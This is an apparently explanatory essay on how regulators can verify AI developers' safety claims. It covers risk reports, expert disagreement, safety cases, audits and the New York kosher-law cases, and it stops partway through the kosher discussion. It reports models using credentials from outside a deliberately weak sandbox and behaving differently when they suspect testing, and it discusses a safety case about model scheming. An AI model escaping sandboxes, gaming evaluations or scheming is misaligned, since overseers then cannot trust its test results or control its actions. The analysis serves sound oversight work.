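# Government verification of AI safety claims that depend on contested expert judgement

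## Safety claims about advanced AI and why experts dispute them

A safety claim about an AI system is a developer's statement that some harm from a model is unlikely or tolerable, either because of the model itself or because of how the developer manages it. Drug makers and aircraft builders make similar statements, and regulators have decades of practice checking them. AI developers have made detailed safety claims for only a few years, about systems that change every few months, and many of these claims rest on judgements that other experts dispute. A government that wants to verify such a claim has to decide how to handle the dispute.

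The safety claims with the most at stake concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several US laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers examine these models with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of programming problems or a staged break-in to a computer network. The larger developers also publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Some laws now require these frameworks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It lists levels of capability and the protections the company plans for each.

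People use "catastrophic risk" to mean different things. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. A company can therefore write in good faith that catastrophic risk, by its own definition, is very low without ruling out a $1 billion cyberattack.

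AI companies make safety claims in several places. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company releases a system card with each new model, covering the model's abilities and safeguards, and periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models and their protections. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable and looser ones on Mythos.) Companies make shorter claims to the general public. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), told customers that strong safeguards against misuse allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Companies also make separate claims to regulators and investors.

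Not every developer has published a safety framework. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, and the institute, a nonprofit, urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to do so. Outsiders have little independent information to compare with the companies' accounts. ETV Bharat pointed out in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that details about the technology's risks have come primarily from the companies themselves.

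Suppose a developer announces that "Model M, with its safeguards, poses a very low risk of contributing, within a year, to a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage." This is more precise than most real claims because it specifies a harm, a sum and a period, but it doesn't express the risk as a number. One expert may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could agree with the claim. Real documents also describe risk in words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates some dangers "unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely" in its section headings. That month the company also raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

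### A real claim that rests on staff judgement

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* contains a claim of this kind about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The claim concerned the danger of automated research. An AI that could do most of the work of scientists and engineers might speed up weapons development, or AI development itself, so much that governments could not adapt in time. Anthropic concluded that the "risk of a catastrophe under this threat model is very low", because Opus 4.6 could not yet do that work.

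The company had run tests, but the results no longer settled the matter. On one internal suite of machine-learning tasks, the model reached or nearly reached the top score on most of them. On a second suite, which Anthropic had built partly from scaled-down versions of its own research projects, the model scored 0.613. That was above the threshold of 0.6, below which Anthropic could rule out the abilities of an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer had chosen that threshold by judgement.

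The remaining evidence was mainly a survey of 16 of Anthropic's technical staff. The company asked them whether the model had a more than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. It reported that none of them believed it did. Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

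METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, then examined the argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so respondents who chose it could have put the risk anywhere from zero to just under half. Anthropic sought clarification only from the five of the 16 respondents who had first given a different answer. Four of them ended up below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. The key question also appeared in a table under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards the reassuring answer.

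METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A claim can be right even when the case for it is weak, so a regulator needs to know whether it is checking the claim or the case for it.

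By September, Anthropic was relying more on staff judgement. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it named its researchers' daily use of the model as the most significant factor in its finding that the model could not replace them. It did not run the older automated tests, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

### How far apart informed people are

Experts disagree more sharply about where AI is heading than about any single model. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That same month Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing researchers of AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI. By contrast, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a median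 estimate of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The median among the tournament's AI experts was 3%.

Surveys find disagreement among AI researchers too. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent loss of human control was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.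 Some of the disagreement may come from experts having read different things.

These figures come from different questions about different periods, and the 2022 and 2023 answers predate every model now in use. Someone who fears a long-run catastrophe can still accept a narrow claim about Model M that covers one year. But judgements of present practice also differ. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company better than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. Anthropic, which received one of the two D+ grades, had by then judged the risks from its own models to be low. The institute publishes averages and keeps individual grades confidential, so the extent of disagreement among the seven reviewers is unknown.

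### Four sources of disagreement

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field without a stable scientific consensus and attributes this to the pace of technical change. More time would help with some disputes, but others would remain. Experts dispute safety claims because data on rare events are missing, because they question what the tests measure, because today's results may not apply to future users and models, and because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

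Experts disagree partly because there is little data on rare events. To show from track record alone, with 95% confidence, that a model's chance of contributing to a $1 billion attack is below 1% a year, a regulator would need about 300 independent model-years of use without such an attack, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. Developers replace their leading models within months. Experts therefore rely on analogy and reasoning about mechanisms, and their reasoning differs. On automated research, Anthropic acknowledged in February that its own staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

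Some disputes concern a test's validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. One of Anthropic's biology tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and still assemble into a virus. In its September system card, Anthropic doubted that good scores meant the designs would work in a laboratory, because the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass others that would yield no functional virus. The company plans to drop the test. Human graders do not remove the problem. Of three chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4.

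A model can also behave differently in tests than in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that was deliberately made weak. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But suspicion of being evaluated also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Experts can therefore disagree about how much of the drop reflects better behaviour and how much reflects better detection of tests, and the percentages alone cannot settle this.

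**Extrapolation to future users and models.** Testers work with today's model and tools, but the claim about Model M covers a year of use by strangers, some of them with tools that do not exist yet. METR had this worry about the staff survey because it doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge how much more others might be able to do with it.

The problem is sharper with future models. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company applies as a doubling of its own rate of progress. In November 2026 it found that Mythos 5.2 did not reach that mark. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, and that the system card's estimate of 1.88 had a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Nobody could confidently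 rule out a doubling on these figures. METR's estimate referred to a newer internal model, but thezvi considered it close enough to compare. By the same account, a day after the release Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models and not on anything it had observed in current ones. More evidence might not have settled the disagreement quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential material its evaluators saw had multiple plausible interpretations.

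Experts who agree on every probability can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. If Model M has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $1 billion attack, the expected loss is $1 million a year, which is small compared with the revenue of a leading model. Someone who runs a hospital network and earns nothing from Model M may see the same risk as an imposition. Ziosi and colleagues place this choice at the planning stage of risk management, where an organisation sets the criteria for how much risk it will accept. In practice, the developer often makes the choice itself. Anthropic judged in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because staying in business lets the company do other useful things. A critic could accept each of Anthropic's risk ratings and still reject that judgement.

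### Weinberg's trans-science

In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions trans-scientific, meaning that they can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer them. Some are precise but would require impractical experiments. In his best-known example, theory predicted that a radiation dose of 150 millirem would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, but confirming this by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. Weinberg also wrote that directly measuring the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident would require building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

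The chance of a $1 billion attack with Model M's help belongs in the same class. Weinberg also counted much engineering judgement as trans-scientific, because engineers must often decide before the data are complete. He included questions of value too, which no experiment could settle. Doubts about validity fit his category less well, because building better tests is ordinary science.

The boundary between science and trans-science can also move. Weinberg's examples suggest that better instruments might slowly bring more questions within science, but the question of automated research has recently moved the other way. Tests that once gave Anthropic a measured answer stopped being useful as models reached the top of the scale, and the company came to rely on staff opinion instead. Weinberg still wanted experts to speak in such cases, and thought their first duty was to say where science ended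 and trans-science began. He gave them no special authority on trans-scientific questions and wanted the public to take part in the debate, with court-style adversarial hearings as one way to conduct it.

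## Sorting a claim into parts that can and cannot be checked

The Model M claim bundles together matters of record, matters of science and a judgement about how much risk people should bear. An auditor therefore begins by taking it apart. Most safety claims about AI split into five layers:

1. Procedure: the developer followed the procedure it promised.
2. Result: the test gave the result the developer reported.
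3. Validity: the test measures the danger.
4. Risk: the results support the stated level of risk.
5. Acceptability: that level of risk is acceptable.

### What settles each layer

Reviewers can settle most questions of procedure from records. If a developer promised to test a model before its staff could use it, dated logs will show whether it did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists sources ranging from organisation charts and internal reports to staff interviews and codebases. It suggests that a reviewer can turn the developer's framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. The developer holds nearly all this material, so the reviewer needs access inside the company. Employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about lapses they have kept from senior managers, though they may also censor themselves.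 The remaining disputes are mostly about wording, such as whether two tests in a year fulfil a promise of "regular" testing.

To check a reported result, an auditor needs the raw transcripts, the scoring rules, the exact version of the model and preferably a chance to run the test again. Outsiders rarely have these. Audrey Tang's *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) points out that no outsider can currently confirm that a lab tested the same system it released, or that its transcript is complete. Operating system makers reduce this problem by giving each component a hash value, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who has the materials should find little to dispute except borderline scores and random variation between runs.

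Validity is harder to settle, as a dispute over a Google DeepMind argument shows. In 2025 the company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, the company reasoned, and its tests suggested that Gemini lacked what it would need. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked whether the test tasks fairly measured these abilities, whether the model really did badly on them, and how far the bad scores carried over to real use. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth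 in deployment. People with first-hand knowledge of the harm, such as security engineers, are well placed to judge how closely a task resembles real conditions.

Even results from a valid test may not hold outside the test conditions, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). To turn a test score into a level of risk, someone has to explain how the harm would happen and estimate how often. The reviewers found counterexamples to DeepMind's explanation. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither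 failure required stealth, so a model might fail every stealth test and still do severe harm. Insurers, incident investigators and security agencies hold much of the evidence on how attacks and failures unfold, but experts who share all of it can still disagree about how often a rare event will happen.

No test can determine whether a risk is acceptable, although evidence about who gains and who loses can inform the decision. Google DeepMind has written that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, the developer must at least state the scale of harm its argument covers. To do the review, they had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Legislators, regulators and the people exposed to the risk all have a claim to decide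 what is acceptable.

### Model M, layer by layer

Suppose Model M's developer promised to have outside testers attack the model's safeguards before release, then reported that the safeguards blocked 990 of the testers' 1,000 requests for help breaking into company networks.

| Layer | Statement about Model M | Evidence, and who can supply it | What people may still dispute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
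| Procedure | Outside testers attacked the safeguards before release | Contracts, dated logs and interviews, from the developer and the testers | Whether a tester who recently left the company counts as "outside" | Checkable now |
| Result | The safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 requests | Transcripts from the testers, and a repeat run by the auditor | Whether a half-useful answer counts as blocked | Checkable now |
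| Validity | The requests resemble those a capable criminal would make | Comparison with real attacks, from security firms and government agencies | Whether criminals would split the work into harmless-looking requests | Checkable with better science |
| Risk | With these safeguards, the chance of contributing to a $1 billion attack within a year is very low | Incident records, loss data and expert estimates, from insurers, agencies and forecasters | How many attackers will try, how much the model adds, and what "very low" means | Checkable with better science, but only in part |
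| Acceptability | People should tolerate that risk in return for the model's benefits | Laws, consultation and evidence on who gains and loses, from public bodies and those affected | Who should bear the risk, and for whose benefit | Value judgement |

The risk entry is qualified because little can be concluded from a 99% blocking rate alone. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Banning accounts after a few refusals would lower that figure, and an attacker with many accounts would raise it again. Researchers can measure these things better than they do now. But for the reasons Weinberg gave, they are unlikely ever to measure the yearly frequency of a $1 billion attack directly, so part of the entry will still depend on expert judgement. The dispute over "very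 low" is the easiest to resolve, because the regulator can ask the developer for a number.

A regulator would do well to decide first what level of risk is acceptable, even though that question comes last in the logic. A regulator that accepts a 1 in 100 risk needs far less evidence than one that allows only 1 in 100,000, and a limit set before the results arrive is harder to change afterwards. A fault in any one layer weakens the developer's case but doesn't prove the claim false, as with Anthropic's staff survey.

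### How a safety case lays out the reasoning

Some developers now put this kind of reasoning into a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. British industry and its regulators developed safety cases after a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them.

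A safety case has claims, arguments and evidence. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The example first specifies which pump is meant, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means, which here is that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Hawkins then argues that the pump meets this standard if it controls each known hazard, and writes separate smaller claims for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The claims are divided further until every small claim rests on a piece of evidence, such as a test report.

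Arguments connect the evidence to the claims, and they are easy to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found this fault in an AI safety case framework that put evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument explaining why the evidence bore on the claim. In a safety case for Model M, the test logs would be evidence, and an auditor could check how the tests were run and what the results were. The case would also need arguments that the test requests resemble real attacks and that blocking them keeps the yearly risk down. Experts would disagree mostly about those arguments.

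*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates top claims that assert safety outright from those that hold only under stated constraints. The words "with its safeguards" constrain the Model M claim, so the case for it no longer holds if the developer loosens those safeguards.

People can challenge a safety case in two ways, which Hawkins calls rebutting and undercutting. Proof that criminals had used Model M in a $1 billion attack would rebut the claim. Evidence that the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it would undercut the argument. The claim might still be true, but the test result would be only weak evidence for it.

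### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, and Hawkins lists her main objections. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest, which is confirmation bias. They often write the case after the design is finished, when they can no longer change much, and the exercise can become mere paperwork. Charles Haddon-Cave found similar problems in his report on a Nimrod military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. He called its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool", but he also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

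Ryan Greenblatt applies the objection to AI in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He writes that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is, and that this problem is worse at a company that would probably go ahead even without a good case. He would rather have companies publish risk reports, in which they present the strongest evidence for and against danger and state which risks the evidence cannot rule out.

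Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the complaint that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. To counter it, Hawkins would have the writers stop after each step of the argument to look for ways it could be wrong, and have independent reviewers later examine the whole argument. The outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case borrowed an idea from Leveson herself and set out to show that the system was not safe. They wrote three counter-cases, which challenged DeepMind's use of its tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its reliance on evidence about the model without matching evidence about the organisation. The review took six people about four person-months, which is a long time given how quickly the industry replaces its models.

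Feakins and colleagues answer Greenblatt differently. They think his criticism applies to the thin version of safety cases that AI developers have borrowed, which concentrates on the moment of release. In established safety engineering, people gather evidence about risk from the first design until the system goes out of use. That describes good practice fairly, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's point that a company has little reason to write an honest safety case if it will release the model whatever the case shows.

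Another argument for safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on developers. Thin evidence then counts against release, whereas in a risk report it may look like permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs to developers but doubts that a poorly made safety case would provoke anyone into strong action. Joshua Clymer, one of the researchers in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of expert views, sees a benefit for the writer, because thinking about safety cases made him take seriously faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A review by Buhl and colleagues, quoted in the same collection, found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

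Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, raise the newer worry that a company under time pressure, with AI drafting the documents, may produce a coherent safety case that no decision-maker understands. They propose testing whether the person signing the case can explain it, challenge it and predict the effects of a change, but they have not yet tried these tests on anyone. It is sensible for a regulator to let the developer, which knows the system best, write the case and to have somebody else look for flaws in it.

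### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law or its own framework requires. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether what the developer did is enough to keep risk acceptable. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction. Laws differ in which of the two they require.

A compliance audit can check whether a developer followed the required procedure and, where the rules require accurate reporting, whether it reported its results accurately. An adequacy assessment must also judge validity and risk. It can then compare the risk with a limit, but the limit must be set by somebody with the authority to do so. An assessor who chooses the limit alone is making a value judgement in a technical report. In practice, the boundary between audit and assessment depends on how the commitments are worded. If a developer promises in its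 framework to run tests "sufficient to detect" dangerous abilities, nobody can confirm compliance without judging whether the tests are sufficient.

Leveson (2014) pointed out in a message to a system safety mailing list that when the rules fix the process of a compliance audit, the company does not select which information to give the regulator, which leaves less room for confirmation bias. But the things that are easiest to audit are often the least directly related to the danger. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of governance, of the systems around a model, and of the model itself. Audits of governance, such as who may approve a release, cost least and stay accurate longest. Audits of the model provide the most information about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly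 as people find new ways around the safeguards.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors both to verify companies' claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against company policy, regulation and industry best practice. That is a sound ambition provided readers can tell which of the two an auditor has done.

### When readers take compliance for safety

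Suppose an auditor correctly finds that Model M's developer kept every promise in its framework, and a newspaper reports that Model M has passed its safety audit. The promised tests may still have been too easy or aimed at the wrong danger, and nobody has checked. Although the audit is accurate, it can create the same false sense of security that Homewood and colleagues warn can come from an inaccurate review.

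The main way that verification of AI safety claims can go wrong is by rewarding companies for making vague promises instead of specific ones. If one developer promises a monthly attack on its safeguards by 20 outside testers and misses a month, while another promises "appropriate testing" and spends an afternoon on it, the first developer gets the worse compliance report despite being more careful. This is plausible given that Greenblatt describes current safety policies as extremely weak and vague.

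In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies that gave their top grade to risky packages of loans before the 2008 crash. Those agencies misjudged the loans, but a compliance report in which every sentence is correct can mislead people just as badly if they misread it.

Auditors can make the misreading less likely. On the first page of a report on Model M, the auditor could state that they confirmed the promised tests took place but did not assess whether those tests would detect a serious threat. Brundage and colleagues want reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope and level of assurance. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. A finding about Model M's safeguards would then expire when the developer changed those safeguards.

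### Rewriting "robust safeguards"

Vague promises make this harder. In September 2026 executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page White House accord under which every frontier developer should have "robust internal processes and controls". An outside auditor is to assess whether the controls operate as intended, but the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test, as the National Law Review notes in *Trump's AI Accord*. An auditor could therefore find that a control had failed and still not know whether it was "robust".

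Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, offers a practical test. Readers should be able to identify a claim's subject, its scope, the threat it addresses, the threshold, the evidence, and the decision that depends on it. "Model M has robust safeguards" supplies a subject and little else. A version with all six might read:

> Version 1.0 of Model M, as offered to the public with its launch safeguards, gives usable help in no more than 1% of single requests from a moderately skilled criminal trying to break into a company network. An outside tester will check this before release with 1,000 requests drawn at random from a large set the developer has not seen. If the claim fails, the developer will delay release until the model passes a new test.

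An auditor could test the claim that at most 1% of requests get usable help by sending 1,000 requests. If the true rate were 1%, about 10 would get usable help, and 20 or more would do so in only about 0.3% of such tests. The auditor could therefore reject the claim at 20 or more. A count between 11 and 19 would call for a larger sample. The parties would also have to agree beforehand on what "usable help" means, perhaps by having two security engineers grade every answer without seeing each other's marks.

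Making the claim more precise also narrows it. The new wording leaves out criminals who spread an attack over many innocent-looking requests, and a developer might choose it for that reason. The regulator should therefore have a say in the wording, and should not accept a precise claim about blocked requests as a substitute for the broader claim about risk. Good drafting can also hide weak evidence, because a carefully written document may rest on tests that no outsider can inspect. Samadi therefore scores how well a document supports its claim separately from how much confidence the evidence deserves.

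The broad claim about Model M is harder to fix. Replacing "very low" with "below 1 in 1,000" makes the developer's meaning clear, but a year without incident would be almost as likely if the true figure were 1 in 100. The developer can help by naming in advance the events that would count against its estimate. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case similarly asked for an explanation of what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. For Model M, the developer might agree to withdraw the claim and reassess it if investigators link the model to any attack that causes more than $10 million in damage.

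## The kosher food cases: when a state may not judge a disputed standard

To stop companies from using a word loosely, a legislature can define it, make false use of it a crime, and send inspectors to enforce the definition, as New York did with "kosher" in 1915. Federal courts struck down the core of New York's law at the start of this century, and the state replaced it with one that inspectors can enforce without deciding what is kosher. A regulator of AI could copy much of the replacement, though the constitutional rule that forced New York to write it applies only to religion.

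Kosher food is food that Jewish law permits people to eat. The rules cover which animals qualify, how to slaughter them, how to soak and salt the meat to draw out the blood, and which foods to keep apart. Shoppers can see little of this in the finished product. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Ran-Dav's County Kosher, Inc. v. State* (1992), kosher food costs more because following the rules takes so much labour. A dishonest seller can therefore make a large profit from a false label.

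### The 1915 law and *Hygrade v. Sherman*

The Second Circuit's *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Weiss* (2002) traces New York's kosher law to a provision the legislature added to a criminal statute on false labelling in 1915. (The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont.) In 1918 a state court read "kosher" in the statute to mean food that met "the orthodox Hebrew requirements", and New York's courts kept to that reading. Orthodox Judaism is one of several branches of the religion, and its rabbis disagree with those of the Conservative branch about some foods, including swordfish, sturgeon and certain cheeses.

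The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Hygrade Provision Co. v. Sherman* (1925). Meat sellers had argued that the word "kosher" was too vague for a criminal statute. The Court answered that people in the trade could usually apply it correctly, and that a seller who honestly believed the food was kosher would not be breaking the law. In *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Rubin* (2000), Judge Gershon of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York noted that the *Hygrade* sellers did not rely on the Establishment Clause, the part of the First Amendment that forbids laws "respecting an establishment of religion". They had little reason to, because the Supreme Court did not apply that clause to the states until 1947.

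### Defeats in New Jersey and Baltimore

Judges had a standard test for the religious question by the time it reached a high court. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down programmes in Pennsylvania and Rhode Island that used public money to help pay teachers in church schools. Under the *Lemon* test, a law had to have a secular purpose, its main effect could neither advance nor inhibit religion, and it could not produce "excessive entanglement" between government and religion, meaning the state's improper involvement in religious questions. In *Lemon*, officials would have had to keep watching the teachers to make sure they left religion out of their lessons.

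New Jersey's 1984 regulations required kosher food to be in "strict compliance with the laws and customs of the Orthodox Jewish religion". Between 1987 and 1989 inspectors recorded possible violations on five visits to a shop called County Kosher. They found calves' tongues with the veins still in them, six boxes of a brand of chicken that had recently lost its kosher status, and blood and a vein in meat meant for hamburgers. The shop's supervisor, an Orthodox rabbi, maintained that it had obeyed Jewish law, but the state brought a consumer fraud case.

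The Supreme Court of New Jersey struck down the regulations in 1992 by four votes to three. The majority thought the state had taken over part of the work of religious supervisors. If a merchant and the state disagreed about what Orthodox law required, a judge would have to decide which of them understood it better. The state first said it would not act against sellers who sincerely followed a different reading of the rules, but it later insisted on a uniform standard, arguing that a merchant could otherwise claim a good-faith belief that pork was kosher. The majority added that a religious rule remains religious even when it is clear and everyone accepts it.

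Justice Stein, who wrote for the three dissenters, thought the majority exaggerated how much theology the inspectors needed. They mostly checked labels, tags and whether a shop kept kosher and non-kosher food apart. Rabbis from four branches of Judaism had sworn that their branches looked to Orthodox Judaism as the source of kosher law and that most of the rules were settled. Stein would have upheld the regulations and let merchants challenge them in the unusual cases where the religious rule was in doubt.

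Stein was probably right about the inspectors' daily work, but one of his examples shows how hard it is to keep religious doctrine out. He said a court could decide, without any reference to religion, whether County Kosher had stored non-kosher chicken. Anyone can check which brand is in the freezer, but somebody with religious authority first had to decide that the brand was not kosher.

The majority still allowed the state to fight fraud by requiring sellers to disclose why they called their food kosher and by punishing sellers who falsely named a rabbi as supervisor. The justices compared this lie to a false claim that a certain laboratory had tested a product. By the same reasoning, a state could punish Model M's developer for claiming an outside test that never happened, and would not have to judge whether the model was safe.

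Three years later, in *Barghout v. Bureau of Kosher Meat and Food Control* (1995), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit struck down Baltimore's kosher ordinance under the Establishment Clause. Maryland's highest court had upheld it under the state constitution, remarking that the great majority of kosher rules were settled. The Fourth Circuit objected that the city had given powers of investigation and enforcement to people it chose for their membership of one religious group. It also rejected the defence that had helped New York in 1925, that a prosecution depended on the seller's honest belief. City officials would still have to consult Orthodox leaders about the standard.

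Two of the three judges in *Barghout* also relied on *Larson v. Valente* (1982), because they found that the ordinance preferred Orthodox Judaism. Under *Larson*, a law that openly prefers one religious denomination must pass strict scrutiny, meaning the state must show a compelling need and a law closely fitted to it. This second reason has become more important since 1995.

### The reasoning in *Commack v. Weiss*

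Brian and Jeffrey Yarmeisch ran a butcher's shop in Commack, Long Island, under the supervision of a Conservative rabbi. In January 1987 an inspector took two packages of steak that the shop had labelled "soaked and salted". A state laboratory found that the surface of the steak was not significantly saltier than the inside. The state concluded that the shop had failed to soak and salt the meat "according to orthodox Hebrew religious requirements".

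The brothers wrote back that they soaked the meat for half an hour, salted it for an hour and rinsed it, then removed the fat and trimmed the surface. They asked what they should do differently. The state filed a complaint without answering, and the brothers paid $300. They had already paid $600 in a similar case over veal spareribs. Trimming may have removed the saltiest layer, in which case a correct laboratory measurement led to the wrong conclusion.

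In 1988 inspectors found lamb tongues in salt water and quarantined them. The state said the salt water had made the tongues "irreversibly" non-kosher. When the shop replied that its rabbi had certified them, the state objected to the veins instead. The brothers sued in 1996 and won in the district court in 2000. The Second Circuit agreed in 2002, reasoning in four steps.

The judges first considered the definition of "kosher", which New York argued nobody disputed. They pointed to disagreements between Conservative and Orthodox rabbis, and to older ones between Jewish communities, such as whether people may eat rice at Passover. New York had taken a side in a dispute within Judaism by treating the Orthodox view as the meaning of the word.

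Inspectors then had to apply the definition to actual meat, which the state described as merely verifying physical characteristics. But an official who declares a steak non-kosher needs a position on what kosher law requires, and can get one only by interpreting that law or by deferring to clergy. Under the Constitution, the state could do neither. The state's own correspondence supported the judges' reasoning. When the brothers asked for details of the charge about the tongues, a government lawyer asked colleagues to find the relevant sections of the Shulhan Aruch, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law. A draft reply explained that a butcher must remove a vein from each side of a tongue and cut off the tip.

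The judges next looked at who influenced enforcement. New York had an advisory board on kosher law, and all six rabbis on it were Orthodox. Another provision required an Orthodox rabbi, or someone he had authorised, to wash certain meat. The state's lawyers conceded in court that this provision was unconstitutional.

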